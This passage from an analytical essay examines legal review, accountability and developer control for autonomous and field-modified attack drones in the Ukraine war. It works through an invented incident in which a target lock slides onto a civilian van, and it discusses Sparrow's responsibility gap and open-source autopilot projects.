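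The reforms were written for the American army, which already has a large corps of military lawyers and a working central office. Ukraine could divide the work between a central office and lawyers in the theatre in the same way, but only if those lawyers have a national review of the original weapon to work from.

### Weapons that go on learning after delivery

All of these arrangements assume that a person changes the weapon and can report it, but some future weapons may change their own behaviour in use. Legal scholars distinguish software that learns only during development from software that keeps learning in the field. A weapon that keeps learning could behave differently within days of passing its review, even if nobody has modified it.

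Before deployment, lawyers probably cannot assess everything a weapon might learn, except in the most tightly limited systems, because nobody can list every situation the weapon will meet or every way it might respond. Many scholars therefore favour repeated reviews while the weapon is in service, with monitoring in between.

The main objection to periodic field reviews is that Article 36 exists to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If lawyers examine a weapon every month, and it learns in the second week to attack closer to civilians, it may do so for two weeks before the next review. The review would then only document harm that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

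Repeated reviews can answer this objection only if each one covers both what the weapon does now and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. That requires firm limits on learning. A drone might be allowed to learn how far ahead of a moving truck to aim, since this improves its accuracy against the same target, but it should not be allowed to learn that attacks succeed more often when it ignores people standing nearby. The change in aim arguably needs no new review if it adds no risk to civilians, but any change that increases that risk does.

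Legal review of weapons that learn in the field also faces severe practical limits. If each of 1,000 reusable drones learns from its own flights, a unit soon has 1,000 slightly different weapons, and lawyers can learn little about the rest by reviewing one. Front-line lawyers would need access to the drones between missions and help from specialists who could interpret the software. A unit can avoid most of these problems by switching off learning in the field, collecting the data and installing one tested update on every drone.

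### The UN talks

States have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular types of weapon. At its review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, the parties gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument, Jurist reports. The conference produced no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, and the parties will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after those two years.

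The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates were considering a proposal at about two in the morning to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three terms, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the references to prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The US favoured voluntary norms. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

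Russia's position matters here because its forces modify drones on a large scale. In September its delegate said existing law already applied fully to weapons with AI and saw no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Existing law includes Article 36, however, so by its own position Russia owes a legal review of its new weapons.

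The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft dated 18 December, says states should review a change to an existing lethal autonomous weapon if it has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on the weapon's anticipated effects. A separate provision would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

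This wording handles two of the difficult cases better than Alcala's threshold does. A failsafe that lets an armed drone keep flying could significantly change the drone's anticipated effects even if its mission stays the same. Retraining after the tyre trick directly changes how the weapon identifies targets. A reviewer could apply both criteria without waiting for a treaty.

What counts as "significant" is still open to argument. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers at a January 2026 consultation questioned the use of "significantly", pointing out that developers update AI systems continuously. In September the group's chair replaced vague terms such as "substantially" with "material" throughout the draft, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript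 of the final session. The change gives a technician no clearer idea of whether this week's update qualifies, though "material" may sound more exact to a lawyer.

During that session Peru stressed the importance of keeping the provisions on legal reviews, including reviews of substantive modifications, according to another United Nations transcript. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The duty to review modifications therefore probably survived, although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report as significantly watered down. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, put on record that it understood the paragraph on legal reviews to impose no obligations beyond those each state already has.

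The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for two restrictions that were not in the July draft. It would have banned autonomous weapons that target people, and it would have allowed other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A bus that had carried troops would not qualify, because it might since have returned to civilian use. The paper also warned that armed groups and states might modify anti-personnel autonomous weapons in ways that make violations worse. Under its proposal, a workshop that added foot soldiers to the targets of an area-search drone would have created a prohibited weapon, which no legal review could approve.

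The experts' text covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the report's adoption that this depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. A drone with a working area-search mode would therefore count even if its unit had orders never to use that mode. Like the US directive, the chair distinguished a particular formation that personnel have identified from a class of objects from which the system chooses, so software that looks for "any oil tank" would fall within the text. The text would not cover a drone that can only follow the truck its pilot has marked, so the duty to review most of the guidance modules that Ukrainian units now add would still come from Article 36.

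## Establishing who answers when a modified weapon does harm

A legal review comes before a weapon's use. If a modified weapon then kills the wrong people, an investigator has to work backwards from the deaths to everyone who built, changed, approved and flew it. The incident, firms and people in the following example are invented, but the faults resemble ones that users have reported.

### An invented incident

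A Ukrainian brigade flies an FPV drone made by firm A. Technician D, a soldier in the brigade's workshop, has added a guidance module from firm B and replaced the drone's firmware with a version written by volunteer C, a civilian programmer. Pilot E finds a Russian military truck on a road in occupied Ukraine and locks onto it from 400 metres. At 80 kilometres an hour, the drone takes 18 seconds to reach the truck.

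After eight seconds, jamming cuts the video and the steering link. Six seconds later a white van overtakes the truck. The two vehicles overlap in the camera's picture, the lock shifts to the van, and four civilians die.

Firm A's own firmware would have stopped the motors 1.5 seconds after the signal failed, and the drone would have fallen in a field more than 100 metres short of the road. Volunteer C's version leaves the module in control when the signal fails.

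| Party | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, drone maker | How its own failsafe worked, but nothing about the changes | Little, once it had delivered the drone |
| Firm B, module maker | In its trials the lock sometimes moved when vehicles overlapped; its manual only recommends "open scenes" | Warned units plainly, or made the module break off when the lock became doubtful |
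| Volunteer C, firmware writer | The firmware lets a module keep steering after signal loss | Told users about the danger near traffic |
| Technician D | Which parts and software the drone carried; all five test flights hit a lone parked car | Tested with two vehicles and the link cut |
| Pilot E | The picture showed a truck, with a van some way behind it | Waited for the van to pass |
| Commander F | Civilians used the road by day; F signed for the modification without asking about tests | Asked for the tests, or kept the drone away from that road |

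Nobody in the incident wanted to kill civilians, and nobody knew everything that made it likely.

### What Ukraine would owe

The state is the easiest party to connect to the deaths. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where those acts broke the rules. Ukraine would be responsible for the acts of the technician, the pilot and the commander, even if one of them had disobeyed orders. Volunteer C is a private person, whose conduct normally counts as the state's only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. That makes little difference here, because soldiers chose, installed and used the firmware.

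It is harder to say whether Ukraine broke a rule. The truck was a lawful target, and the law of war tolerates some accidental civilian deaths. But Article 57 of the protocol requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. A few test flights with a second vehicle in view were feasible and might have revealed the fault. If Ukraine never legally reviewed this kind of module, that would be a separate breach.

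State responsibility suits harm with scattered causes because nobody has to prove that one person knew about all of them, but it is hard to enforce. Under international law, a victim's own government usually brings the claim. The people in the van were probably Ukrainians, so the government that would normally bring their claim would be the one that had caused the harm. Their families would have to sue it in its own courts or turn to the European Court of Human Rights.

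Other states are unlikely to have to answer for the harm. If volunteer C lived in the Netherlands, Russia might argue that the Dutch government should have stopped the work. The Lieber Institute's *The Law of Crowdsourced War* (2023), an analysis of civilians who supply Ukrainian units, calls such claims tenuous.

### Criminal liability of the pilot and the commander

War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers intentionally directing an attack against civilians and launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Krikunenko (2026), in *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack*, explains that investigators must establish what the pilot could see, whether the person in the picture was recognisably a civilian, and what else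 was nearby.

Krikunenko describes a Russian drone that chased a market vendor in Kherson in August 2026. The man tried to show the pilot the vegetables he was selling, but it kept coming and exploded near him. He survived. A long chase like this is strong evidence of intent if a pilot was steering. If a target lock was engaged, software was steering, and footage of the chase proves only that someone placed the lock and did not cancel it while the link held. In such cases, investigators should find out whether the drone carried a guidance module.

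Pilot E marked a military truck, so a recording of the first eight seconds would largely clear E of attacking civilians intentionally, but it would not settle whether E knew enough about the risk. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowing only that a lock might slide does not meet that test. However, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who besieged Sarajevo. By that standard, a pilot who had seen several locks slide and still fired into traffic might be guilty, but Pilot E had never seen a lock slide.

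Commander F is in a similar position after one attack, but further attacks could change that. Suppose F learns that the lock slides in 14 percent of attacks with another vehicle close by, then orders 20 more such attacks. Each will probably go as planned, but the chance that at least one goes astray is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95 percent. A prosecutor could argue that F knew civilians would be hit in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that a court must judge each attack separately, and with a 14 percent risk in each, that argument might well succeed.

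Command responsibility, under which superiors answer for crimes by their subordinates, is of limited use here. According to Krikunenko, Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to a military commander who had actual control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, stop or report them. A commander is not liable under this rule if no subordinate committed a crime, and a drone is not a subordinate. The rule would apply if F's pilots had deliberately been locking onto civilian vans and F had ignored the complaints.

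Ukraine added command responsibility to its Criminal Code in October 2024. Babel's *Ukraine became a full party to the Rome Statute of ICC* says the new rule covers commanders who knew about war crimes and ignored them. A prosecutor would have to check whether the code also includes the Statute's wider "should have known" standard.

Ordinary carelessness is more likely to lead to a charge under domestic law. Ukraine's Criminal Code punishes soldiers who break the rules on handling weapons and injure or kill someone as a result, although it isn't clear that this covers an attack on the enemy. Since 2022, Ukrainian law has given soldiers "combat immunity" for consequences they could not have foreseen with reasonable care, or that were a justified risk. The immunity does not cover violations of the laws of war. A warning from firm B in the workshop's files would make it much harder for the commander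 to argue that the sliding lock was unforeseeable.

Technician D could be the easiest person to accuse of carelessness, because D knew the drone best and left a record of inadequate tests. But it would be unfair to blame only D, because a commander who never asks about tests has more power to prevent the harm than a technician who runs too few.

The volunteer and the staff of the two firms are even less likely to be convicted of a war crime. International criminal law also covers people who intentionally help others commit a crime, but the volunteer and the staff meant to help soldiers hit military trucks.

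### Claims against the manufacturers

Firm A has a strong defence because its drone would have fallen in the field if someone else had not removed the function that would have brought it down. Ukraine's 2011 law on defective products follows the older European model, under which a maker is not liable for a defect that arose after it released the product. A claimant would have to find a fault in the original drone that contributed to the deaths.

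Firm B is more exposed because its own trials had shown that its module might do this. The argument would depend on what the manual told customers. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that if makers have clearly told their customers that a weapon may attack the wrong target, responsibility passes to those who send it into battle anyway. Sparrow is writing about moral responsibility, but product liability law also gives weight to warnings. The manual's phrase "recommended for open scenes" does not clearly warn that the lock can jump to a passing van.

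Because volunteer C gave the firmware away, anyone claiming compensation from C would have to rely on ordinary negligence, and C may have no money to pay. New EU rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They would help people claim against a module maker in the EU, but they exempt free and open-source software developed outside a business.

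Even a good claim can fail because the harm happened in war. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for a fighter, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the US government and the companies that made the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected both claims and held that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people against whom the military directs force in combat. A Ukrainian court need not follow that reasoning, which fits the van less well because pilot E directed force at the truck.

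The brigade or the defence ministry may have a better chance than the families of winning a case against firm B, since either could sue under its contract if the module did not perform as described. Any damages would go to the buyer, but the threat of a claim would give module makers a reason to disclose what they know about sliding locks.

### Whether a volunteer coder takes part in the fighting

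Volunteer C may face little risk of prosecution for the van, but could lose protection from attack by writing the firmware, because civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. If the enemy captures them, they have neither a soldier's immunity from prosecution nor the right to prisoner-of-war status. Technician D, by contrast, belongs to the armed forces, whose members are lawful targets at any time, whatever their duties, unless they are out of the fight through injury or surrender, as the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* explains.

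No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities, but ICRC guidance (2008) sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be specifically designed to do so in support of one side and to the detriment of the other. Firmware that gets attack drones through Russian jamming arguably meets the conditions on harm and purpose, so the dispute is about whether it causes the harm directly.

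The ICRC considers an act a "direct" cause of harm if it causes the harm in one step or is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does. Designing and producing weapons normally falls outside this definition, as does assembling an improvised bomb in a workshop, but planting or detonating the bomb falls within it. The experts the ICRC consulted disagreed about whether armed groups that build such bombs might sometimes be preparing a particular operation. A volunteer who adapts firmware for one brigade is in a similar position to these bomb-makers, somewhere between a factory worker and a member of the weapon's crew.

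The legal scholar Michael Schmitt would consider how critical the act is to the use of force. Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) reports that he has used this test to argue that nuclear scientists may be legitimate targets. By the same test, volunteer C might become a target if an entire sector of the front depended on C's firmware. Critics object that an attacker could describe almost any talented specialist as critical.

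Völkerrechtsblog proposes a middle position, in which an engineer who operates targeting software in an ongoing campaign may be taking a direct part in hostilities without knowing about each strike, while one who works on the same company's general software is not. The United States weighs five considerations, including the military significance of the activity, and has not accepted significant parts of the ICRC guidance. In the Lieber Institute's analysis of volunteer supply chains, only people at the very last stages seem likely to lose their protection from attack.

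Three versions of the volunteer's work show where these views diverge:

- C publishes a general build that any unit can download. This is weapon design, and C remains protected on the ICRC's view. Schmitt's test could lead to a different answer if the build were important enough.
- C rewrites the failsafe every week to defeat the jammers in one brigade's sector. The ICRC's view would probably still protect C, but Völkerrechtsblog's reading might not, because the work serves a particular campaign.
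- C sits with the crew and adjusts the software for that afternoon's attack on the truck. This is help with a specific operation, and C takes a direct part under any of these views.

The ICRC's test is better for programmers because it depends on what a person is doing. An enemy can seldom judge how much a unit relies on one programmer, and a mistake would kill a civilian. Additional Protocol I also requires its parties to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt.

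However, a programmer with civilian protection may still be at risk in a workshop. The ICRC notes that a civilian driving an ammunition truck far from the front keeps protection even though the truck is a lawful target. Similarly, Russia could lawfully attack a workshop that arms drones, but it would have to count volunteer C among the expected civilian casualties.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

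Each party in the invented incident has some defence, which may suggest that nobody is responsible when a machine kills the wrong people. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, develops this concern into an argument against autonomous weapons as such. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To fight a war justly, we must be able to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes, civilian deaths above all.
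2. If a kind of weapon typically makes this impossible, using it is unethical.
3. Unless they were negligent, the designers of a truly autonomous weapon are not responsible for its choices, because they could neither control nor predict them.
4. The commander is not responsible either, because orders influence such a weapon without determining what it does.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires something that can suffer.
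6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that to act as though nobody need answer for enemies' deaths is to treat them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He supports the third premise by analogy with parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. He also compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but do not fully understand their moral weight, to show that something can act by itself without being responsible.

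The van does not fit this argument well. Sparrow's example is a weapon that knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. He accepts that existing weapons are more like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the attack accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A target lock that slides from one group of pixels to another is much more like a shell going astray than a weapon deciding what to attack. Sparrow also accepts that nobody may be to blame for an individual accident, as long as the weapon doesn't typically cause such accidents.

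His concern also covers weapons that are only partly autonomous. He points out that a fighter pilot may rely on software to tell friend from foe, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the software is wrong. The same question applies to a drone that suggests targets to a hurried operator.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must be responsible and argue that someone can be. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, since that person has volunteered. The arrangement would work for resignations, discipline and compensation, but not for a war crimes trial, where the court needs proof of what the person intended or knew.

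*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the journal that published Sparrow's, rejects the argument as incoherent. One way to support that objection is to ask whether the weapon really chooses. If it does, it seems to be something that could be held responsible for its choice. If it only runs software that people wrote, installed and launched, those people are still responsible. This is persuasive for today's drones, but less so for a future system that learns and forms goals, because the example of the child soldier suggests that one can make real choices without being fully responsible for them.

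The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses the fifth premise, which it calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Whatever one concludes about advanced robots, punishing an FPV drone would achieve nothing, and the drone is usually destroyed in its own attack.

Sparrow's fourth premise also omits much of what a commander controls. Commander F could not steer the drone in its last ten seconds, but F chose the road, the time of day and the weapon. People can answer for such a choice, if it was careless, even when they did not control everything that followed. For most modified drones, the practical difficulty is proving who was careless.

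### Whether modification widens the gap

In the invented incident, each person knows a different part of the explanation. Firm B knows that the lock can slide, volunteer C knows that the drone will fly on without a signal, and commander F knows about the civilian traffic. Together these facts make the deaths foreseeable. But a criminal court judges each defendant on what that person knew, so it cannot combine what six people knew to convict one of them. If a single company had built the whole drone, its engineers would at least have had a chance to connect these facts.

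Modification can also make responsibility clearer. In Ukraine, the commander's signature on the act of change in technical condition links a named person to the decision. Factory products seldom have a similar record, since a decision about a failsafe may have passed through several engineers and managers whom outsiders couldn't identify.

Whether commander F can fairly be held responsible depends on what F learned before signing. If the act only lists an added module, the families can blame F for signing it, but the signature doesn't show that F had a fair chance to prevent the deaths. This is close to the injustice Sparrow feared for commanding officers. If firm B's warning, a note on the changed failsafe and the technician's test results were attached, F would have to restrict the drone's use or knowingly accept the risk.

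Ukraine's current rules probably widen the gap in practice because, according to published accounts, they don't require test results and may not cover firmware. A single attached page would do a lot to narrow it.

Some commanders might prefer not to receive that page, and some technicians might hesitate to record a failed test because a prosecutor could later read the record. Brigades could reduce both problems by treating a missing record as a more serious fault than a failed test. A technician who reports that the lock slid in two of ten flights has done the job properly, and a commander who ignores the report should answer for ignoring it.

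### What evidence survives

The best evidence often covers the least important moments of an incident. In the invented incident, the ground station could have recorded the first eight seconds, including the truck, the pilot's mark and perhaps the on-screen sign that the lock was engaged. The lock slid six seconds after the link failed, so any record of that was only on the drone, centimetres from its explosive charge.

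Investigators would therefore know much more about what the pilot did than about what the software did. This helps an honest pilot, whose recording shows the truck. It can also help a dishonest pilot who switched to the van in the last second before the link failed, because the recording might contain only a blurred frame or two of the switch and the pilot could blame the module. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

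Video from a second drone sometimes shows what happened after the attacking drone lost its link. The New York Times reported that another drone was streaming the attack live when the Bumblebee lost its link near Borysivka. Such a video could show the van overtaking the truck and the attacking drone changing course. Investigators could tell whether a person or the software caused the change only if they could match the video's timing to the ground station's record of the lost link.

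After the Zaporizhzhia strike, officials reported recovering a computer module from the wreckage that still held code and terrain images. But the hypothetical drone's wreckage would lie in occupied territory, where Russian forces could collect it and publish only what suited them.

Survivors and witnesses are often the main source of evidence about an attack. *Killzone* (2025), a report by the Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds on Russian short-range drone attacks along the lower Dnipro, is based on interviews with 39 survivors and witnesses and three technical specialists, and on analysis of open-source material. Witnesses can describe how a drone followed a car, how long it hovered and whether any soldiers were nearby, but they can't tell from the ground who or what was steering it.

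Much of the useful evidence about a modification is still in the workshop: the record of the change, the firmware file, the test notes, messages to the volunteer, and other drones from the same batch. It can disappear within days if the unit launches or updates those drones. After a suspected wrong strike, the commander should set aside at least one identical drone, leave its software unchanged, and copy the ground station's recordings before anyone reuses the storage.

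Investigators could then fly that drone unarmed towards two vehicles that pass each other, cutting the link at the same point. If the lock slides in 3 of 20 flights, pilot E's account becomes much more credible, though this would not prove that the fault occurred that afternoon. If the lock never slides, the account is weaker but still possible, because an occasional fault might not appear in 20 flights.

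### Which court could hear the case

Ukraine signed the Rome Statute in 2000 and ratified it in 2024. The United Nations' *C.N.440.2024.TREATIES-XVIII.10 (Depositary Notification)* (2024) records Ukraine's declaration under Article 124 that, for seven years after the Statute takes effect for it, the country does not accept the ICC's jurisdiction over war crimes "when it is likely that the crime was committed by its nationals". The Statute took effect for Ukraine on 1 January 2025, so the period runs to the end of 2031. Ukraine does not seem to have withdrawn the declaration.

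Lawfare reports that Ukrainian military and security officials were concerned about exposure to the International Criminal Court (ICC). According to Human Rights Watch (2024), only France and Colombia had used Article 124 before Ukraine, and their limits on the court's jurisdiction have since ended. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine ratifies Rome Statute but must address concerns over ICC jurisdiction* points out that the article covers only war crimes, so the ICC could still hear charges of genocide or crimes against humanity.

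The declaration's legal effect is uncertain. Article 124 lets a new member exclude war crimes allegedly committed by its nationals or on its territory, and Ukraine excluded only those by its nationals. Before it joined, Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction through two earlier declarations. Amnesty International notes that the second of these covers crimes throughout Ukraine from 20 February 2014, with no end date. Judges might have to decide whether the new limit overrides that acceptance.

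If the limit is valid and pilot E and commander F are both Ukrainian, the ICC could not try either of them for a war crime before 2032 unless Ukraine withdrew the declaration. The limit would not protect a foreign volunteer, or a Russian crew that did the same thing on Ukrainian territory. The court's jurisdiction could therefore depend on whose drone it was, which may be in dispute because both armies use similar hardware.

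Ukrainian courts can try both sides, and they already have more drone cases than they can easily handle. Krikunenko reports more than 16,000 criminal cases over attacks on civilians by short-range drones since the start of the full-scale invasion, with 967 people killed. In June 2026 Ukraine's security service notified ten operators from one Russian regiment, in their absence, that they were suspected of war crimes. Investigators say the ten tracked people in Kherson and sent drones at them. These accusations are about deliberate attacks, so prosecutors can rely on evidence of who was flying and what the operators saw.

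No prosecution over a field modification seems to have become public. The Zaporizhzhia strike comes closest, because investigators have physical evidence of the software's role, but that drone's computer may have been fitted at a factory rather than in the field.

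## What developers can and cannot control after delivery

In the invented incident, firm A built a drone that would have fallen harmlessly in a field, and four people still died. Yet rules for dangerous products put most of their weight on the developer. The reasoning behind them runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers determine how a system behaves.
2. The system behaves in use as it did when they released it.
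3. So a law that makes developers release only safe systems will make those systems safe in use.

The argument works well for an airliner, because airlines must keep each aircraft in an approved configuration and document every change. It also works fairly well for an AI model that a company runs on its own servers, since customers never have a copy they could alter. In both cases, the second premise stays true long after delivery because someone controls changes to the system.

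The first premise does not hold for the drone in the incident. Firm A, firm B and volunteer C each determined part of its behaviour, but none of them determined how the three products would work together, because technician D combined them.

The second premise fails whenever a workshop changes how a drone behaves, and the argument can fail even if nobody touches the software. The journalist David Hambling writes in *Moving Targets* (CTC Sentinel, 2025) that the typical bomb-dropping Mavic is an unmodified drone with a 3D-printed harness. It flies as DJI designed it to. Requiring DJI to ship reliable flight software would only make this weapon more accurate.

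The conclusion also depends on the law being enforceable against the developer. Ukrainian law can bind NORDA, but Ukraine has no practical way to enforce it against the Russian volunteers who wrote TLRS.

Duties on developers are still worth having. A fault in firm B's tracking software affects every drone that carries the module, and firm B is best placed to correct it at the source. How much more developers can do depends on the control they keep after delivery.

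### Six means of control

| Means | What it can stop | What it costs a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in limits | Careless flights, for example near an airport | A rescue crew may be unable to fly where people need help |
| Signed software | Installation of altered firmware, for as long as the check holds | A unit has to wait for the maker to fix a fault or counter new jamming |
| Remote updates or shutdown | Further use of a faulty or stolen drone, if it connects to the maker | The drone depends on a channel that an intruder could take over |
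| Licence terms | Use by companies that fear a lawsuit | Uncertainty for anyone whose work comes close to the forbidden use |
| Refusal to sell | Direct purchases in bulk | Civilians in the same country lose access too |
| Withholding support and parts | Long use of drones that need repairs | Crews may miss safety fixes |

Built-in limits work best on people who have no strong reason to remove them, such as a hobbyist who strays towards an airport and may be glad of the warning. But a soldier whose drone broadcasts its identity and location has a strong reason to stop the broadcast, and Hambling reports that people in the war alter Mavics for this purpose "on an industrial scale". The 1001 firmware also removes DJI's other limits, so a soldier who installs it only to hide from detectors loses protections that might have prevented an accident near an airfield. If makers let authorised users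 switch off one limit at a time, more drones might keep the others.

Signed software has a mixed record of preventing modification. Altered versions of DJI's signed firmware spread widely, though the controllers of two newer models withstood the tests that DJI commissioned. A software lock only has to hold for as long as the drone model stays at the front, which might be 18 months.

A theatre command could hold the signing key instead of the manufacturer. A workshop could then write new firmware but could run it on combat drones only after the command's engineers had tested and signed it. This would preserve some of the workshop's freedom and produce a record of every version. It would also create a queue, and a unit losing drones to a new jammer might not accept even a two-day wait.

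A manufacturer can shut down a drone remotely only if the drone can receive the command, so it cannot stop one that flies on in target lock after losing its radio link. DJI says it cannot shut down its drones remotely, and an army would have good reason to avoid a weapon that a foreign manufacturer could ground during a battle. Attackers are another danger. Shakirov concludes from the attack on the 1001 servers that customised firmware creates dependencies which attackers may understand better than defenders do.

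Licence terms have the least effect on soldiers. A breach of DJI's ban on modification only gives the company a legal claim, which is of little use against a volunteer whose name it doesn't know. Terms may work better between companies. A drone manufacturer that wants to keep buying a guidance module will probably accept a clause requiring it to test the module on each new airframe.

DJI also suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022. More than three years later, Hambling described its Mavic as the de facto standard for small-unit reconnaissance in the war. DJI has about 70 percent of the world market, so buyers can presumably get its drones through other countries. Buyers get around limits on electronics in the same way. Hambling writes that even Russia's state manufacturer of long-range attack drones uses commercial electronics, many of them smuggled in from the West. Refusing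 to sell may raise prices and delay deliveries, but it hasn't stopped the supply, and it cuts the maker off from users who could report faults.

Withholding support and spare parts matters little for an FPV drone that explodes on its first attack. It could matter more for a Mavic that a crew hopes to fly for months, but workshops do their own repairs, and Ukrainian rules let units take parts from damaged drones. DJI's refusal to service drones in military hands has not visibly reduced their use.

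### Open-source authors

Most of these controls work only if the developer has something to withhold. Open-source developers have already published their code and have no customers to refuse.

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine sent FPV drones against long-range bombers and other aircraft at five Russian airbases, and damaged or destroyed aircraft at four of them, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) explains that the drones navigated with ArduPilot, the open-source autopilot program, which let them continue along their paths autonomously. Hambling adds that pilots steered the drones remotely and that AI targeting, carried as a backup, guided some to their targets.

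Two of ArduPilot's creators commented publicly on its use in Ukraine's drone attack. Chris Anderson wrote on LinkedIn, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy," according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Jason Short wrote on X that he would never have predicted this outcome and had "just wanted to make flying robots". He also wrote that the drones had taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers. That was probably too high, since *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare* (Hamill, 2025) cites an American estimate of about 20 aircraft hit and 10 wrecked.

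Both men were speaking for themselves, and the project does not seem to have issued a statement on the strikes. It had set out its general position seven years earlier in a code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018). Developers pledge not to knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems that use the software. They may not alter the source code for that purpose, or knowingly design, test or use armed systems that run the software, even in their private time. Maintainers can reject contributions and ban people who break the rules. The code of conduct binds only members of the development team, and anyone else can download the software without accepting it.

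The team knew before the strikes that this achieved little. In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases*, a thread on the project's forum, one developer acknowledged that people were using ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts. The developer wrote that the team could do little beyond declining to support or advertise such uses. Military uses are also hard to separate from civilian ones, because the project supports search and rescue. Another participant had always felt uneasy about functions for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because a drone that can drop a bag accurately can also drop a bomb accurately.

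Someone asked in *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW* how the software coped with jamming. Someone replying on behalf of the project said that the project took no part in any war and would not discuss military matters. The person who asked doubted that the Russians would struggle with the same moral dilemma.

This policy makes armed drones less safe for their crews, because the people who know the software best will not examine an armed version and a crew cannot ask them whether a changed failsafe is dangerous. But a developer who made an armed drone safer for its crew would also be helping to build a weapon, which the code prohibits. A reviewer should expect no help from the project and look for someone outside it with the same expertise.

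ArduPilot has since extended its rule to AI coding assistants, which its guidelines prohibit from generating code that supports weaponization. The guidelines apply to contributions to the official project, but a unit's programmer works on a separate copy.

ArduPilot could in theory forbid military use in its licence. Amanda Brock, who heads the open technology organisation OpenUK, told Hamill that under open-source licensing, developers don't judge who uses software or for what, and leave that to lawmakers. She compared restricting open source because of the strikes to banning knives after a knife attack. Her view is unsurprising given her position, but there is also a practical argument for it. A new licence would normally govern only new versions, so armies could keep using the old ones, and a state at war might ignore the licence.

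Open-source developers do have one lasting influence through the defaults they choose, because an altered build inherits every function that the people modifying it leave alone. If Betaflight's developers improve how a hobby drone behaves after a crash, some attack drones will probably also become safer for their crews, though no one intended it.

### Who gains the control that makers lose

When a drone maker loses control of its product, someone else usually gains some of that control. A unit that adds Underdog modules depends on NORDA for every software update. Nazar Bigun, NORDA's co-founder, began working on guidance after front-line pilots told him that fewer of their attacks were succeeding. The New York Times reported that the company then supplied modules to collaborating drone teams, collected their feedback and listed early hits on its bulletin board. NORDA may well know more about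 how a host drone behaves in combat than the firm that built the drone.

The volunteers who wrote the 1001 firmware removed DJI's limits, then took over DJI's role by restricting who may install the firmware.

The components of basic FPV drones are mainly Chinese, according to Hambling, and many guidance modules run on widely sold small computers. A government or company that cut off these supplies could reduce the number of drones an army builds, but it would have much less influence over how each drone behaves, because a general-purpose computer runs whatever program its owner installs. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Nvidia could confirm that modules in photographs were its products, but nothing suggests that it could have prevented their use.

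Companies that train guidance software are better placed to influence behaviour. They could require units to report failures, supply updates only for tested combinations, or refuse to let the software search for targets by itself. These conditions would have some force as long as the enemy keeps changing its jamming, so units need frequent updates.

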